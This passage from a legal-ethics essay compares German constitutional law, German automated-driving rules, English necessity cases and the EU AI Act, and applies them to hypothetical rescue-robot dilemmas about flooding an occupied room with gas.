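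Six people who said they often flew challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court declared section 14(3) void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, mainly because it violated human dignity, which the German constitution treats as inviolable. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens. The court held that if the state shoots them down, it treats them as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others".

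The judges then rejected several arguments that also arise in the Fire case:

- **Consent.** They called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" that people agree to be shot down by boarding a plane. By the same reasoning, working in a building with a gas system would not amount to accepting death from the gas.
- **Certain death.** They held that people have the same right to life however little time they have left. They added that officials could rarely be sure that the passengers were doomed.
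- **The people on the ground.** The state must protect them too, but it may use only means that the constitution allows.

The second answer conflicts with Foot's view that trapped cavers may use dynamite on a man who will drown anyway. Even if the person in Room A had a 95% chance of dying in the fire, the German judges would give that person full protection.

The court also has a broader idea of using someone than the doctrine of double effect does. Shooting down the plane would work just as well with no passengers on board, so their deaths look like a side effect, but the judges described them as killed "as a means to save others". The judges seem to have been concerned that the state alone decides whether helpless people live, even when its plan doesn't need them to be there. A designer who used double effect to defend the gas could not count on a German court to agree.

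The judges also doubted that a minister could know enough in time. Pilots and cabin crew told them that fighter pilots can see little of what happens inside a hijacked plane, that messages between the cabin, cockpit and ground are unreliable, and that the situation can change within seconds. A robot's estimates of who is in a room and how the fire will spread raise a similar worry.

The judges did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, who can save themselves by turning back. They still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this kind of emergency. They left open whether someone who ordered an aircraft shot down would be guilty of a crime, and whether people might have to sacrifice themselves when an attack aims to destroy the state itself.

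### The German ruling in the Fire case

A German law authorising a public fire service to flood Room A would very probably be unconstitutional under the 2006 reasoning. The person in A has an even stronger complaint than the airline passengers, since nothing threatens that person except the gas. Having more people in Room B would not change this, because the judges set no number of lives above which the state may kill the innocent. The constraint is therefore absolute, except possibly in the case of attacks on the state, which the judges left open.

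It is less clear how the ruling applies to a private owner. The judges decided what a legislature may authorise the state to do, so a hotel that installed an automatic gas system would face different questions, mainly under criminal and safety law.

It is also unclear how likely a death must be before the prohibition applies. Debris from a plane carrying only attackers might kill people below. The judges treated this risk as something to consider before each shooting, not as a reason to forbid all such shootings. They may therefore allow some risk to innocent people even though they forbid a law that authorises killing them. This suggests a robot might be allowed to flood a room that is very probably empty, but it does not show whether a 4% chance that someone is inside is low enough.

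The Rescue case raises no such problem, because the robot kills nobody. The judges give the state wide discretion in how it protects lives, so a fire service may send the robot to Room B, but the judgment does not require it to.

### From aircraft to driverless cars

In 2016 the German transport minister asked a commission of 14 experts, led by a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, for ethical guidelines on automated driving. The commission published 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). For unavoidable accidents, it prohibited any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

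The last two parts seem to conflict. The commission explained that a program that reduces everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compared such a program to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. This is much the same argument as the one about the five office workers, who each face a lower risk beforehand if the robot always floods Room A.

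The commission refused to draw that conclusion. It held that a vehicle may not sacrifice one person to save several others, and that killing by an autonomous vehicle is wrong "without exception". It did not explain exactly where reducing injuries ends and offsetting victims begins, but it did say that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. If that rule marks the line, a car that will hit somebody whatever it does may take the path with fewer victims, but it must not swerve into a bystander. The person in Room A is more like the bystander, though the comparison is imperfect because the people in Room B did not create the fire.

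The commission thought the answer might be different if several people were already in immediate danger and the only aim was to save as many as possible. It then seemed reasonable to choose the action by which the fewest people would die. This supports going to Room B in the Rescue case, but the members could not agree on every point and recommended further study.

The commission was also reluctant to have anyone program such decisions. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver is not to blame. The commission argued that a court makes this judgement afterwards, about one person in one emergency, so it cannot easily be turned into a general instruction written beforehand. An operator who released the gas in a panic might therefore be excused, but a designer who had years to think probably would not be.

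### The 2021 road traffic law

Germany turned part of this advice into law in 2021. According to the Library of Congress's English summary of the act (2021), an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If injury to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

The law has no equally clear rule about the number of victims. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. A car might therefore be allowed to choose the path with fewer victims, as long as it ignores who they are. This is an inference from the lack of an explicit ban, and the 2006 judgment would still count against a program that deliberately killed someone who was safe.

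The German government's explanation of its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), limits the rules to areas open to public road traffic, so they don't cover a robot in a hospital corridor. The bill also lets autonomous vehicles of fire and rescue services depart from the technical requirements when their work strictly requires it, provided they take due account of public safety.

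Copying the ban on using personal traits into a rescue robot's rules would interfere with triage, which depends on physical condition. A robot that could not consider someone's breathing or bleeding could not carry out START. A sensible version of the ban would let the robot use signs of urgency and the odds of survival, but not age or disability in themselves.

Two other provisions in the bill show how differently cars and rescue robots need to behave. A car that loses its secure radio connection must enter a "minimal-risk" state, which usually means finding a safe place to stop. In the Rescue case, stopping is the worst thing a robot could do. A car must also refuse a manoeuvre ordered by its human supervisor if it would endanger people in traffic or bystanders. Under the same rule, the robot in the Fire case would have to refuse an operator's order to release the gas. It would be overruling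 a person to avoid killing, whereas people who want a human to make the decision usually worry about a machine that kills without permission.

### Necessity in English law

English courts have approached similar cases through necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater evil. In 1884, judges rejected this defence for Dudley and Stephens, the sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder and sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. A German court could itself have excused the sailors by finding that they acted unlawfully but were not to blame.

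The Court of Appeal was more willing to allow a killing in 2000, in a case about conjoined twins. The weaker twin depended on her sister's heart and lungs, and both would probably have died within months if they stayed joined. The judges allowed surgeons to separate them, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker twin. Their reasons differed. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity and set three conditions: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and cause harm that is not out of proportion to the harm it avoids.

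Flooding Room A might meet the last condition, since one death is fewer than the 2.8 expected in Room B. But the deaths in Room B are harder to call inevitable, because each person there has a 0.3 chance of surviving. More importantly, the weaker twin was going to die soon whatever the surgeons did, and her sister was dying because of her. Neither is true of the person in Room A. An operator who released the gas in England would therefore have little reason to expect the defence of necessity to protect her from a murder charge.

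English and German law differ more when the person in A will certainly die in the fire anyway. An English court could compare that person to the weaker twin and allow the gas, though the judges in 2000 stressed how unusual their case was. The German judges refused to give less protection to people who were about to die. An English designer would still have a problem, because the surgeons had a court's permission for one operation on two known patients, while a robot's rule would apply to fires that no court had considered.

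### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Point 5(d) of its Annex III (reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*) classifies as "high-risk" systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medics, set priorities between calls, or triage patients in emergency healthcare. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that the law places these systems under a specific framework rather than banning them.

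The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, registering the system and assessing whether it conforms to the law, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The Act also requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them in use, though an operator may still trust them too much.

Software like RoboScout's would probably count as high-risk if a civilian ambulance service in the EU used it to sort casualties. It is less certain that a robot choosing between two rooms is setting priorities for dispatch, and flooding a room with gas to stop a fire is neither dispatch nor triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on point 5(d), and the law firm Osborne Clarke reports that, under the draft, one listed use can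 make an entire combined system high-risk. A triage module could therefore make a robot that also does other tasks high-risk as a whole, including the part that controls the gas.

The duties do not apply yet. *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, an article by the software vendor RAYVN, reports that amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2027. Some other dates in the Act did not change.

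Neither the classification nor these duties specify whom to save. A company could document and register either a robot that follows the maximising rule or one that never releases gas into an occupied room. A German fire service that bought the maximising robot would still have to take the 2006 judgment into account.
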